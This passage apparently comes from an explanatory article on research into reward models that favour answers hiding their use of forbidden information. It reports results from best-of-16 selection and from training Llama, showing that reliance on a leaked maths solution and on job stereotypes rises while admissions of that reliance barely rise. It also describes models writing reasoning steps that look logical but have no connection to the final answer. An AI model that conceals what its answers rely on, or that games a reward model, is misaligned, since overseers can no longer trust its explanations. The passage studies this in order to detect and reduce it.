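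On the maths task, the reward model gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the forbidden solution and lower scores to those that disclosed using it. This rewards a model for using the solution without disclosing it. The table shows the results when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses.

| Measure | Single response | Best of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths: correct answers (%) | 75.2 | 93.6 |
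| Maths: gain from having the solution (points) | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Maths: admitted using the solution (%) | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers (%) | 56.7 | 72.4 |
| Pronouns: effect of mentioning the job (points) | 7.6 | 20.9 |
| Pronouns: admitted relying on the job (%) | 23.3 | 30.3 |

The pronoun task gives the clearer evidence. The effect of mentioning the job rose by about 13 points, while admissions rose by only 7. On the maths task, the gain from having the solution fell slightly, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the selected responses relied on the solution more. They still relied on it heavily, though, and almost never admitted it.

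Training Llama on the reward model's preferences had similar effects. In seven of eight comparisons, the forbidden information affected answers more than before, but admissions of using it did not increase as much.

Scoring each reasoning step separately may not solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that learned to write steps the reward model scores as logical but that have no connection to the final answer.

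Ferreira and colleagues had more success when they also gave the reward model evidence from outside the text, which was whether Llama's answer changed when they removed the forbidden information. The reward model could then penalise responses that had relied on this information without mentioning it. This reduced the number of misleading explanations, but it requires developers to know in advance which information to remove.
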